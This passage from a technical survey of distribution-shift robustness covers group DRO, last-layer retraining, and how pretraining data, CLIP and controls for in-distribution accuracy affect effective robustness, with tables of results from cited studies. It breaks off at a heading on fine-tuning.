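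Class labels, which every training set has, are sometimes enough to define useful groups for group DRO. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, where one class is rare, group DRO over classes raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7% in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. They chose models by worst-class accuracy. In their comparison of selection rules on CheXpert, this rule gave worst-group accuracy only 0.4 points below the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy gave 30.9 points below it. This makes it more plausible that selection by ID accuracy hid some of the effect of group DRO over answers on TableShift.

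The gains on Waterbirds seem to count as effective robustness, but only to a shift in the proportions of the labeled groups. These gains aren't evidence about robustness on ImageNetV2, where nobody knows which groups to label.

### Gains from the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network, but most of its gain seems to come from the last layer. An image classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which weights those numbers to choose a class. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting, which trains a network with ERM and then replaces only the final layer. The method trains the new layer on a small dataset in which every group is equally common, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

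Izmailov and colleagues applied this procedure to networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, it raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, so that network had evidently learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background. The group DRO network started at 90.6% and ended at about 90%. Across their six datasets, features from group DRO and other group-based methods were never more than 1 to 2 points better than ERM features once the last layer had been retrained.

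The same study shows a limit of group DRO on FMoW-WILDS, where the groups are regions but the test satellite images are also newer than the training images. Worst-region accuracy was about 33% with group DRO and 31% with ERM, and retraining the last layer of the ERM network raised it to about 42%. The retraining images came from the same years as the test images, so part of this gain may come from information about the change over time, which the region labels alone do not provide.

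*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining the last layer on new data greatly improved on ERM when the new data had better group balance than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. The experiments used ResNet-50 on images and BERT, a pretrained language model, on text. Earlier work had reported gains even when the new data were as unbalanced as the training set, which would mean a model could rise above the ERM trend without any information about groups. Two methods that seem to work without group labels help mainly because they balance the groups indirectly. One equalizes the classes, and the other gives more weight to examples that the ERM model gets wrong.

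### A second line for retrained models

If retraining the last layer removes most of the difference between objectives, the remaining differences between models must come largely from their features. Izmailov and colleagues compared ERM networks with many architectures and kinds of pretraining, and plotted worst-group accuracy against average accuracy before and after retraining the last layer:

| Dataset | Models | Slope before | R² before | Slope after | R² after |
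|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 78 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 40 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | 40 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

(Slopes are on ordinary percentage axes. For the X-rays, the vertical axis shows how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones in the worst group.)

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the retrained models fall close to a second line, well above most of the ERM models. The fit is looser on FMoW-WILDS, and the chest X-ray models barely follow a line. Retraining often failed to improve the X-ray models, perhaps because they already weighted their features correctly.

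The horizontal axis still shows each network's average accuracy before retraining, while the vertical axis shows its worst-group accuracy after retraining. The second line therefore cannot serve as a baseline for ρ unless the average accuracy of the retrained networks is also measured. It does show that a network with better ID accuracy usually has better features for the worst group too.

Better pretrained networks move along this line. ConvNeXt Large, a modern image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds after retraining, compared with 91.1% for the ResNet-50. Even before retraining it reached 88.9%, nearly matching group DRO with a ResNet-50. On CelebA, by contrast, no ERM model exceeded 51% before retraining, and the one that reached 51% had a lower average accuracy than the largest ConvNeXt. After retraining, the best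 network reached 92.2%.

Yang and colleagues varied the pretraining data of one architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B, and found a similar contrast between Waterbirds and CheXpert:

| Pretraining data | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, retrained | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million images | 51.2 | 80.4 | 40.4 | 70.1 |
| Larger ImageNet, 14 million images | 69.9 | 87.2 | 47.5 | 69.1 |
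| Instagram photographs with hashtags, 3.6 billion | 82.7 | 87.5 | 48.7 | 72.5 |
| CLIP's captioned images, 400 million | 40.4 | 78.2 | 42.2 | 68.8 |

(Worst-group accuracy in percent. "Retrained" means with a new last layer.)

With pretraining on Instagram photographs, the ERM model came within 5 points of its retrained version on Waterbirds but fell 24 points short on CheXpert. Most of such a gap can be closed without group labels. In a second comparison that used none, a new last layer raised this network's worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 52.5% to 71.3%. The amount of pretraining data does not alone determine the result, since the ERM model that started from CLIP did worse on Waterbirds than the one pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet images, although CLIP was trained on more data. The table gives no ID accuracies, so it does not show whether these models moved along the ERM line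 or above it.

Waterbirds may also exaggerate the benefit of pretraining, because the larger ImageNet has many of the same kinds of birds among its classes. Izmailov and colleagues took an ordinary ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new last layer, and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

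### Other measures of performance

A model can be far above the trend in worst-group accuracy and still do worse on other measures. Yang and colleagues plotted several measures against worst-group accuracy, and two rose with it on every dataset they show. These were adjusted accuracy, the average accuracy on data where groups are equally common, and balanced accuracy, the average accuracy when classes are weighted equally.

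They call this "accuracy on the line", but it differs from the trend Miller and colleagues described. Adjusted accuracy is already measured on a reweighted distribution, so the plot compares two OOD accuracies. With four groups, the worst group also has a quarter of the weight in adjusted accuracy, which produces some correlation by itself.

Worst-case precision fell as worst-group accuracy rose. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision for any class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model flags 50 of them and 20 healthy patients, and another flags 80 of them and 180 healthy patients. If the sick and the healthy are the two groups, the second model has the better worst-group accuracy, 80% instead of 50%. But only 31% of the patients it flags are sick, compared with 71% for the first model,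 and its average accuracy is 80% instead of 93%.

Group DRO avoided this trade-off in the benchmark's Waterbirds results with known groups, where it had a worst-group accuracy of 78.6% and a worst-case precision of 70.9%, compared with 69.1% and 60.7% for ERM. Calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, tends to be lower when worst-group accuracy is higher. This is a benefit, although Yang and colleagues list calibration error among the measures that conflict with worst-group accuracy because the correlation is negative.

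## Surveys of models pretrained on large datasets

In the Gaussian model, a classifier can only leave the line with information about the shift, which outside training data can provide. Many image models were trained on far more photographs than ImageNet contains. Surveys of these models show how far outside data moves them above the line in practice.

### Extra training images and ImageNetV2

The testbed of Taori and colleagues includes 30 models trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. The extra images come from larger versions of ImageNet with thousands more classes, from the photo collection YFCC (100 million images), from Instagram (a billion images) and from JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images internal to Google. Their results on ImageNetV2 vary widely:

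| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet with 11,000 classes | 76.2 | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101, four sizes | Instagram | 82.7 to 85.4 | +1.3 to +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, NoisyStudent | JFT-300M | 88.3 | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | 79.2 | −0.2 |
| BiT-M, a wide ResNet-101 | ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 84.8 | −1.4 |

The median ρ of the 30 models is about +0.8 points. Thirteen exceed about +1.0, the top of the range for ordinary models, but nine have a negative ρ. Even NoisyStudent, the most accurate model in the testbed, loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts a loss of 8.6.

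The number of extra images explains little of this variation. NoisyStudent and the ResNet-101 in the table both used JFT-300M, but only one of them is above the line. They differ in size, and only NoisyStudent uses self-training, in which one network labels the extra images and another learns from the labels. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter.

Comparing different versions of the same network removes the effect of architecture. Five networks in the testbed have a version trained only on ImageNet, one with extra YFCC images and one with extra Instagram images:

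| Network | ImageNet only | With YFCC | With Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 (+0.5) | 72.6 (+1.2) | 73.3 (+1.7) |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 (−0.8) | 79.2 (+0.5) | 81.2 (+1.4) |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 (+0.1) | 80.3 (+0.4) | 82.2 (+1.3) |
| ResNeXt-101, smaller | 78.2 (−0.1) | 80.9 (+0.5) | 83.2 (+1.4) |
| ResNeXt-101, larger | 79.3 (−0.3) | 81.6 (+0.7) | 84.3 (+1.2) |

(ImageNet accuracy in percent, with ρ on ImageNetV2 in brackets.)

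In every row, Instagram images raised ρ by 1.2 to 2.1 points over the ImageNet-only version, and YFCC images raised it by less. The training procedure changed along with the data, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

Most of the accuracy gain on ImageNetV2 comes from higher ID accuracy, which moves the model along the line. Based on the logit line for ImageNetV2, the ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 63.3% and the Instagram version about 71.5%. Higher ID accuracy accounts for about 6 points of this 8-point improvement, and higher effective robustness (ρ) for only 2.

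Taori and colleagues also consider whether extra data might help only once a dataset is so large that ID accuracy has nearly stopped rising. That would explain why subsampling ImageNet had no effect on ρ in their experiments. The ResNet-18 is evidence against this idea, because its ρ rose even though its ID accuracy is only 73%. But a network that small may already be close to the highest ID accuracy it can reach.

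### Renditions and video frames

Extra data has a much larger effect on ImageNet-R, where ρ reaches +29.1 points. The best models on this test and on ImageNet-Sketch are NoisyStudent and several networks trained on Instagram images. The effect is again uneven, as several networks trained on YFCC or on the larger ImageNet have a ρ close to zero or negative.

The Instagram images may include renditions such as paintings and drawings, which ImageNet mostly lacks. Taori and colleagues asked the Instagram dataset's creators how common renditions are, but had not received an answer when they published. If renditions are common, the high ρ mainly shows that a model does well on kinds of images it has seen. If they are rare, the model has learned something from ordinary photographs that carries over to art.

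On the two video tests that score a model on its worst frame, NoisyStudent was the only extra-data model with both high accuracy and a substantial ρ. Its ρ was +2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +7.4 on YTBB-Robust.

Taori and colleagues concluded that training on more diverse data was the only intervention in their study that helped on several natural shifts. They called the gains small and inconsistent, and thought robustness on real data would probably need new algorithms. CLIP, which OpenAI released the following year, produced much larger gains.

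### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP learned from images paired with captions instead of class labels. It has an image network and a text network, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training moves the list for an image closer to the list for its own caption and away from the lists for other captions.

The resulting classifier needs no labelled examples of the task. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, a user only has to supply the names of the categories. Each name goes into a short caption such as "a photo of a dog", the text network encodes the captions, and the model predicts the class whose caption is closest to the image. A model used this way is called a zero-shot model, and on ImageNet it uses none of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

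OpenAI compared its best CLIP model, which uses the vision transformer ViT-L, with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

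The two models have equal ID accuracy, so the last column is close to CLIP's ρ if the ResNet-101 is on the line. The ResNet-101 is on the line for ImageNetV2, where the logit line predicts 64.1% for a model with 76.2% ID accuracy. CLIP is about 6 points above the line, nearly three times the best result among the 30 extra-data models.

The ImageNet-A difference overstates CLIP's advantage. The test contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same design, so it probably fails on many of the same images, but the images weren't chosen to be hard for CLIP. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover only some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and models with equal accuracy over all the classes may still differ on that subset, but this could hardly explain differences of 40 or 50 points.

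OpenAI also fitted a new linear classifier to CLIP's image features, using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. The trend line predicts that shifted accuracy will rise with ImageNet accuracy, so average effective robustness (ρ) fell.

Later surveys found the same pattern in other CLIP models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) studied models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on five natural distribution shifts from ImageNet. For every type of network, the zero-shot models had the highest effective robustness. Further training on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness, but a significant part remained. Ordinary supervised ImageNet models had no effective robustness and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted data.

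*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) adds a comparison of relative robustness (τ). Every CLIP model had higher effective robustness (ρ) than standard ImageNet models on the natural shifts, and the CLIP models also improved τ on every natural shift except ImageNetV2. The likely reason for the exception is that many CLIP models are less accurate on ImageNet than the standard models in the comparison, and a few points of ρ do not make up for that on a test so similar to ImageNet. On the rest of the benchmark, CLIP generally did not improve on standard models.

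### Pretrained models on other tasks

Outside the ImageNet family, pretraining sometimes leaves ρ unchanged. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on other tasks. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam-WILDS they followed a different line.

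Zero-shot models behaved differently even on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet classifier can label CIFAR-10 images without training on them if its classes are mapped to CIFAR-10's ten. Miller and colleagues found that such models follow a separate line. This matches Awadalla and colleagues' survey of question answering, where only models without full fine-tuning lay above the trend.

Pretraining alone does not put a model above the line. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the task's own data can raise both ID and OOD accuracy but leave the model on the same line as ordinarily trained models. This fits the Gaussian model, where outside data improve OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts only if they contain information about the shift. Photographs of everyday objects presumably contain little information about how satellite images change over time.

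### Pretraining and robust objectives, shift by shift

People often claim that pretraining data matters far more for robustness than the training objective. The results on ImageNet's shifts support this on some tests more than on others:

| Test | Robust objective | Extra training data | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Up to +0.75 (AdvProp) | Up to +2.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | +22.7 (adversarial training with denoising layers), +7.5 (AdvProp) | Up to +29.1 | +51.2 |
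| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | +6.7 (average of adversarially trained models) | +2.4 (NoisyStudent) | – |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | +4.9 (average of adversarially trained models) | +7.4 (NoisyStudent) | – |

(Values of ρ in percentage points. For CLIP, the table gives the difference from the ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy.)

On ImageNetV2, extra data raises ρ slightly more than robust objectives do. In the fairest comparison, which keeps the network the same, AdvProp changed ρ by between −0.4 and +0.6 points, while Instagram images raised it by 1.2 to 2.1. AdvProp needed no new images, whereas the Instagram versions used a collection hundreds of times the size of ImageNet. Only CLIP has an advantage of several points on this test.

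On renditions, adversarial training and extra data have similar best values of ρ but very different accuracies. The adversarially trained network with a ρ of +22.7 lost some ImageNet accuracy, and its τ was only +5.7. The most accurate model without extra data scored 57.8% on ImageNet-R, and CLIP scored 88.9%. For classifying paintings, CLIP would help far more than any robust objective in the testbed. The same probably holds for sketches, where CLIP's lead over the ResNet-101 is 35 points.

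On the two worst-frame video tests, adversarially trained models had higher ρ on one and NoisyStudent had higher ρ on the other. NoisyStudent kept its high accuracy, but most of the adversarially trained models did not.

The testbed has no DRO models, so it can't directly show that pretraining beats DRO on ImageNet's shifts. That claim is based on the large gains measured for pretraining and on the expectation, from theory and tests on other data, that reweighting would gain little.

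When the groups are known, a robust training objective can help more than pretraining on a large dataset. On CelebA, group DRO with an ordinary ResNet-50 had a far higher worst-group accuracy than any ERM network in the survey by Izmailov and colleagues, whatever its pretraining. On Waterbirds, the best pretrained ERM network came close to group DRO but did not match it.

Pretraining on large, diverse data has a larger effect than group DRO when the test contains kinds of images that the task's training set lacks. The reverse is true when the training set contains the relevant groups but in the wrong proportions. A designer can use both methods.

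### Controlling for more than one ID accuracy

All the values of ρ for ImageNet's shifts are calculated with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, even for zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labelled images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues argue that this choice creates most of CLIP's apparent advantage.

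One study trained some models on ImageNet and others, using CLIP's method, on 15 million captioned images from YFCC. It built a second ID test set from YFCC by matching captions to ImageNet class names and holding out a balanced sample. When ImageNetV2 accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lie above the ImageNet models, but when it is plotted against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models mostly lie above the YFCC models. The OOD accuracies are the same in both plots, so the choice of ID test set alone determines which group seems more robust.

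This happens because a model does worse on an ID test that doesn't match its training data. The lower ID accuracy lowers the OOD accuracy that the line predicts, which raises ρ.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Model A is trained on ImageNet and scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on a test set of captioned web images. Model B is trained on web images and scores 50% on ImageNet and 75% on the web test set. Both score 56% on the shifted data. Suppose that ImageNet-trained models with 50% ImageNet accuracy score 25% on the web test set and 30% on the shifted data. Model B then has a ρ of +26 points relative to the ImageNet line. If web-trained models follow the mirror image of this pattern, model A also has a ρ of +26 points when web accuracy is on the horizontal axis, even though neither model copes better with the shift than the other.

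Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. If x is the accuracy on the first ID test set and y the accuracy on the second, the baseline is

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

This is a plane in three dimensions instead of a line in two. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the offset b come from an ordinary least-squares fit to all the models. In the example, w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.3 reproduce all the shifted accuracies, so models A and B both have a ρ of zero.

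To fit the plane, they trained models on random subsets of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They repeated the exercise with 15 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The table shows how much higher the average ρ of the caption-trained models is than that of the ImageNet models:

| Test set | YFCC, one ID test | YFCC, two ID tests | LAION, one ID test | LAION, two ID tests |
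|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-R | +6.2 | +1.5 | +18.9 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +3.2 | +0.8 | +16.3 | −0.4 |
| ObjectNet | +4.3 | +0.5 | +6.1 | +0.6 |

(Differences in percentage points, computed from the published group averages.)

With two ID test sets, almost all of the advantage disappears. The plane also predicts OOD accuracy much better than a single line through all the models. On ImageNet-R with the LAION models, R² rises from 0.22 to 0.98, and the average prediction error falls from 9.2 points to 1.3.

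The same method explains the zero-shot results on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 accuracy as the only ID measure, ImageNet models had an average ρ of +3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 and +2.8 on CINIC-10. With ImageNet accuracy as a second measure, these averages fell to +0.6 and −0.5.

### How much the plane explains

A plane could fit the results well even if CLIP's training method gave models an advantage on shifted data, so a ρ of zero doesn't prove that the advantage is absent. Models trained on different amounts of one dataset form roughly a line in the three-dimensional plot, and any two parallel lines lie in a common plane. If the method gave every caption-trained model the same advantage, measured in logits, a plane could still perfectly fit both these models and the others, because their higher accuracy on captioned images would account for the advantage in the fit.

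Two further results make the explanation of Shi and colleagues more convincing. The models trained on mixtures of the datasets, which need not lie on a plane through the other two groups, have an average ρ within 0.2 points of zero. And the plane predicts fairly well the accuracy of downloaded models that played no part in the fit. For the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, ρ changed as follows:

| Test set | One ID test | Two ID tests |
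|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | +6.9 | −1.4 |

The remaining 7.5 points on ImageNet-R are several times the typical error of the fit, so the plane does not fully explain the results there. Shi and colleagues also found gains in two other kinds of models. SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with a method that learns from images alone, averaged +3.2 points. LAION models whose weights were an average of those before and after fine-tuning reached +4.7. They drew no firm conclusion from these gains, since both methods may change what counts as the training distribution.

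The method needs an ID test set for every training distribution, so it cannot assess models with private training data, such as OpenAI's CLIP. This matters most for ObjectNet, where OpenAI's model led the ResNet-101 by 40 points and OpenCLIP's ρ with one ID test was only about 7. These two figures use different baselines, but we can't tell from a plane fitted to LAION models whether the rest of OpenAI's lead would also disappear.

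Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than standard image classifiers. Their conclusion is about the source of CLIP's advantage on shifted images. CLIP's accuracy on renditions is 88.9% whichever baseline one uses, while the ResNet-101 with equal ImageNet accuracy gets only 37.7%, so CLIP is still the better choice for classifying shifted images.

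If the plane is right, pretraining on captioned web images makes a model good at a wider range of images, which raises its accuracy on the shifted test sets, but doesn't make it better at handling images unlike those it learned from. The test sets may not even be OOD for such a model, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, because its training images may include similar drawings and paintings.

Whether pretraining or a robust objective does better therefore depends on the measure. CLIP is far more accurate on renditions. The best adversarially trained network might be ahead in robustness beyond what the training data explain, with a ρ of +22.7 against OpenCLIP's +7.5. But those two numbers come from different baselines, and Shi and colleagues did not place any adversarially trained models on their plane.

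## Controlled experiments on pretraining data and fine-tuning

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in the source and number of its training images, its use of captions, its contrastive loss (which matches images to captions) and its use of written class descriptions. A survey of finished models can't separate the effects of these differences. To find out which of them raises effective robustness (ρ), researchers have retrained models with one ingredient changed and the others fixed.

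### Captions, losses and prompts

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues ran several controlled experiments for *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test the effect of captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. This text includes the class name for 94% of the images. They then trained one ResNet-50 on the images and captions with CLIP's method, and another on the images and labels as an ordinary classifier.

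On most natural shifts, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line. A model trained on the full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 24.0% on ImageNetV2, where the logit line predicts about 23%. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained CLIP text network raised accuracy but not ρ.

In the opposite experiment, Fang and colleagues started with 15 million images from YFCC, a dataset on which CLIP's method does produce a positive ρ, and removed nearly all of the language. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same photograph. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two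 models had similar effective robustness.

Andreassen and colleagues found a related result with a classifier trained on JFT-300M's class labels rather than captions. They mapped JFT's classes to ImageNet's and applied the network without training it on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below zero-shot CLIP's, but its ρ on ImageNetV2 was about the same.

The contrastive loss doesn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues tested existing networks trained on ImageNet with three contrastive or related methods, and all had little or no effective robustness. They also tried over a hundred ways of describing the classes to a trained CLIP model, including captions padded with random words. Some descriptions raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect.

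That leaves the images themselves and their number. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number without a new experiment, citing the earlier finding that random subsets of ImageNet leave ρ unchanged. This is the weakest step in their argument. Andreassen and colleagues pretrained networks on random fractions of JFT-300M and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and the peak ρ during fine-tuning rose with the fraction, up to a plateau. The ImageNet finding may hold only when the training images come from the same distribution as the ID test set.

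These experiments are good evidence that captions and contrastive losses matter little for ρ when the images stay the same. However, all of the losses were averages over the training data, so the experiments did not test a worst-case loss such as DRO's.

### Mixing data sources

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution. If diversity were the cause, training on several datasets combined should produce a more robust model than training on any one of them. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) with six datasets of captioned images from Flickr (YFCC), general web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions), Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and Wikipedia. Each dataset had 5 to 15 million images, and every model was a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

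No collection was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on Reddit images had the highest ρ on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, the two web collections and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest. On ImageNetV2, models trained on all six collections fell on the same line.

Nguyen and colleagues found that combining two image collections produced models with robustness between that of models trained on either one alone. Models trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION followed a line between the YFCC and LAION lines, and using all 30 million images did not move it. As the researchers varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one collection's line to the other's. They saw the same pattern in ordinary ResNets trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, so it is not specific to CLIP.

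For any one shift, the mixture of two sources is less robust than the better source alone. A designer who knows that the deployment data will contain sketches should add images that help with sketches, since adding others can dilute the benefit. Averaging the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, gave results on the same line as a single model trained on the mixture, so the designer can estimate the effect of a new source without retraining on everything.

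These comparisons use ImageNet accuracy as the only measure of ID accuracy, so the objection of Shi and colleagues applies here too.

### Removing images that resemble the test

LAION contains sketches and paintings much like those in the OOD tests. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in the dataset, but only 35% of those with no similar counterpart.

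To measure how much this matters, they removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They started with a 200-million-image version of LAION and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that. This left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They measured similarity using the features of an existing CLIP model, which reflect both content and style.

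Removing 8.3 million images in this way lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged at about 68%. Models trained only on ImageNet with that ImageNet accuracy score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the deleted images account for about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of effective robustness on this test. On ImageNet-R, the corresponding deletion lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

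The procedure deletes only close matches, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that CLIP generalizes well to images unlike those it trained on. If a test image shows a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats and chairs can stay in the training set, and CLIP may learn from them how drawings generally depict objects.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole visual domain instead. They sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, and used these labels to train classifiers that could sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images were renditions. Even the training set from the 2023 experiment still had at least 6.4% after all the deletions. The researchers then built a set of 57 million natural images and a set of 16 million renditions, and trained CLIP on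 several combinations of equal total size:

| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

(Average accuracy in percent, on test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind.)

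CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contains none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. The 17.8% may even be too high. On new images, about 5% of those the classifier labeled natural were something else, so a few million ambiguous images or renditions may have remained in the "natural" training set.

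The effect on ρ differed between shifts. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist of photographs, CLIP trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, its effective robustness was much lower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that its performance on renditions drops to levels similar to ImageNet-trained models.

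Most of CLIP's advantage on renditions therefore comes from having trained on images of that kind. The 2023 experiment is consistent with this if the remaining drawings taught CLIP to recognize objects in a drawn style. Training on natural images also helps somewhat. A model that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, but adding renditions always helped much more than adding the same number of natural images.

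Nobody has run the equivalent test for the shifts made of photographs. For ObjectNet, for example, it would require removing every photograph with similarly unusual viewpoints and backgrounds from LAION, and no one has clearly defined which photographs those are. CLIP's ρ on these shifts might come from coverage or generalization, or from the choice of ID test set.

ImageNet also contains some renditions. According to the same classifiers, they make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of the training set, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images. Reweighting methods such as group DRO could in principle give these images more weight to help with a shift to paintings and drawings. But there are only a few thousand of them spread over 1,000 classes, compared with millions in LAION.

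### Pretraining data and language models

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied which training choices affect how well a language model's performance carries over from one dataset to another. They used losses instead of accuracies because small language models often score no better than chance on a benchmark even as their loss improves. They plotted loss on held-out general text on the horizontal axis and loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions on the vertical axis. The benchmark loss is low when the model assigns those answers high probability.

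In such a plot, the points from one training set-up follow a curve called a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curve has the same role as the trend line for accuracies, so only a change that affects how performance transfers produces a new curve.

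Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared over 6,000 checkpoints. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into units, had a minor effect, as did switching between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Model size, context length and the optimizer settings they tried made almost no difference.

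Their comparison of models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, illustrates the result but also shows how much it can depend on the choice of benchmarks:

| Pretraining data | Architecture | General text | Five benchmarks | Without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 4.49 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 4.32 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 4.65 |
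| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.74 |
| The Pile, uncopyrighted part | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.76 |

(Average losses, where lower is better. The last column is computed from the published losses on the other four benchmarks.)

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their benchmark losses differ by 0.74. Most of this difference comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic and professional subjects. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational content, so coverage is again a likely explanation. Without MMLU, the difference is only 0.16, about the same as between Llama and Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu. These six models alone would not establish that data matter more than architecture. The main evidence in *LLMs on the Line* is the full set of curves, which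 includes more benchmarks and many more models.

All the models were trained on the standard next-word loss. The paper mentions other work in which gradually adding layers during training produced markedly different scaling, so it doesn't claim that only data can change the curve.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

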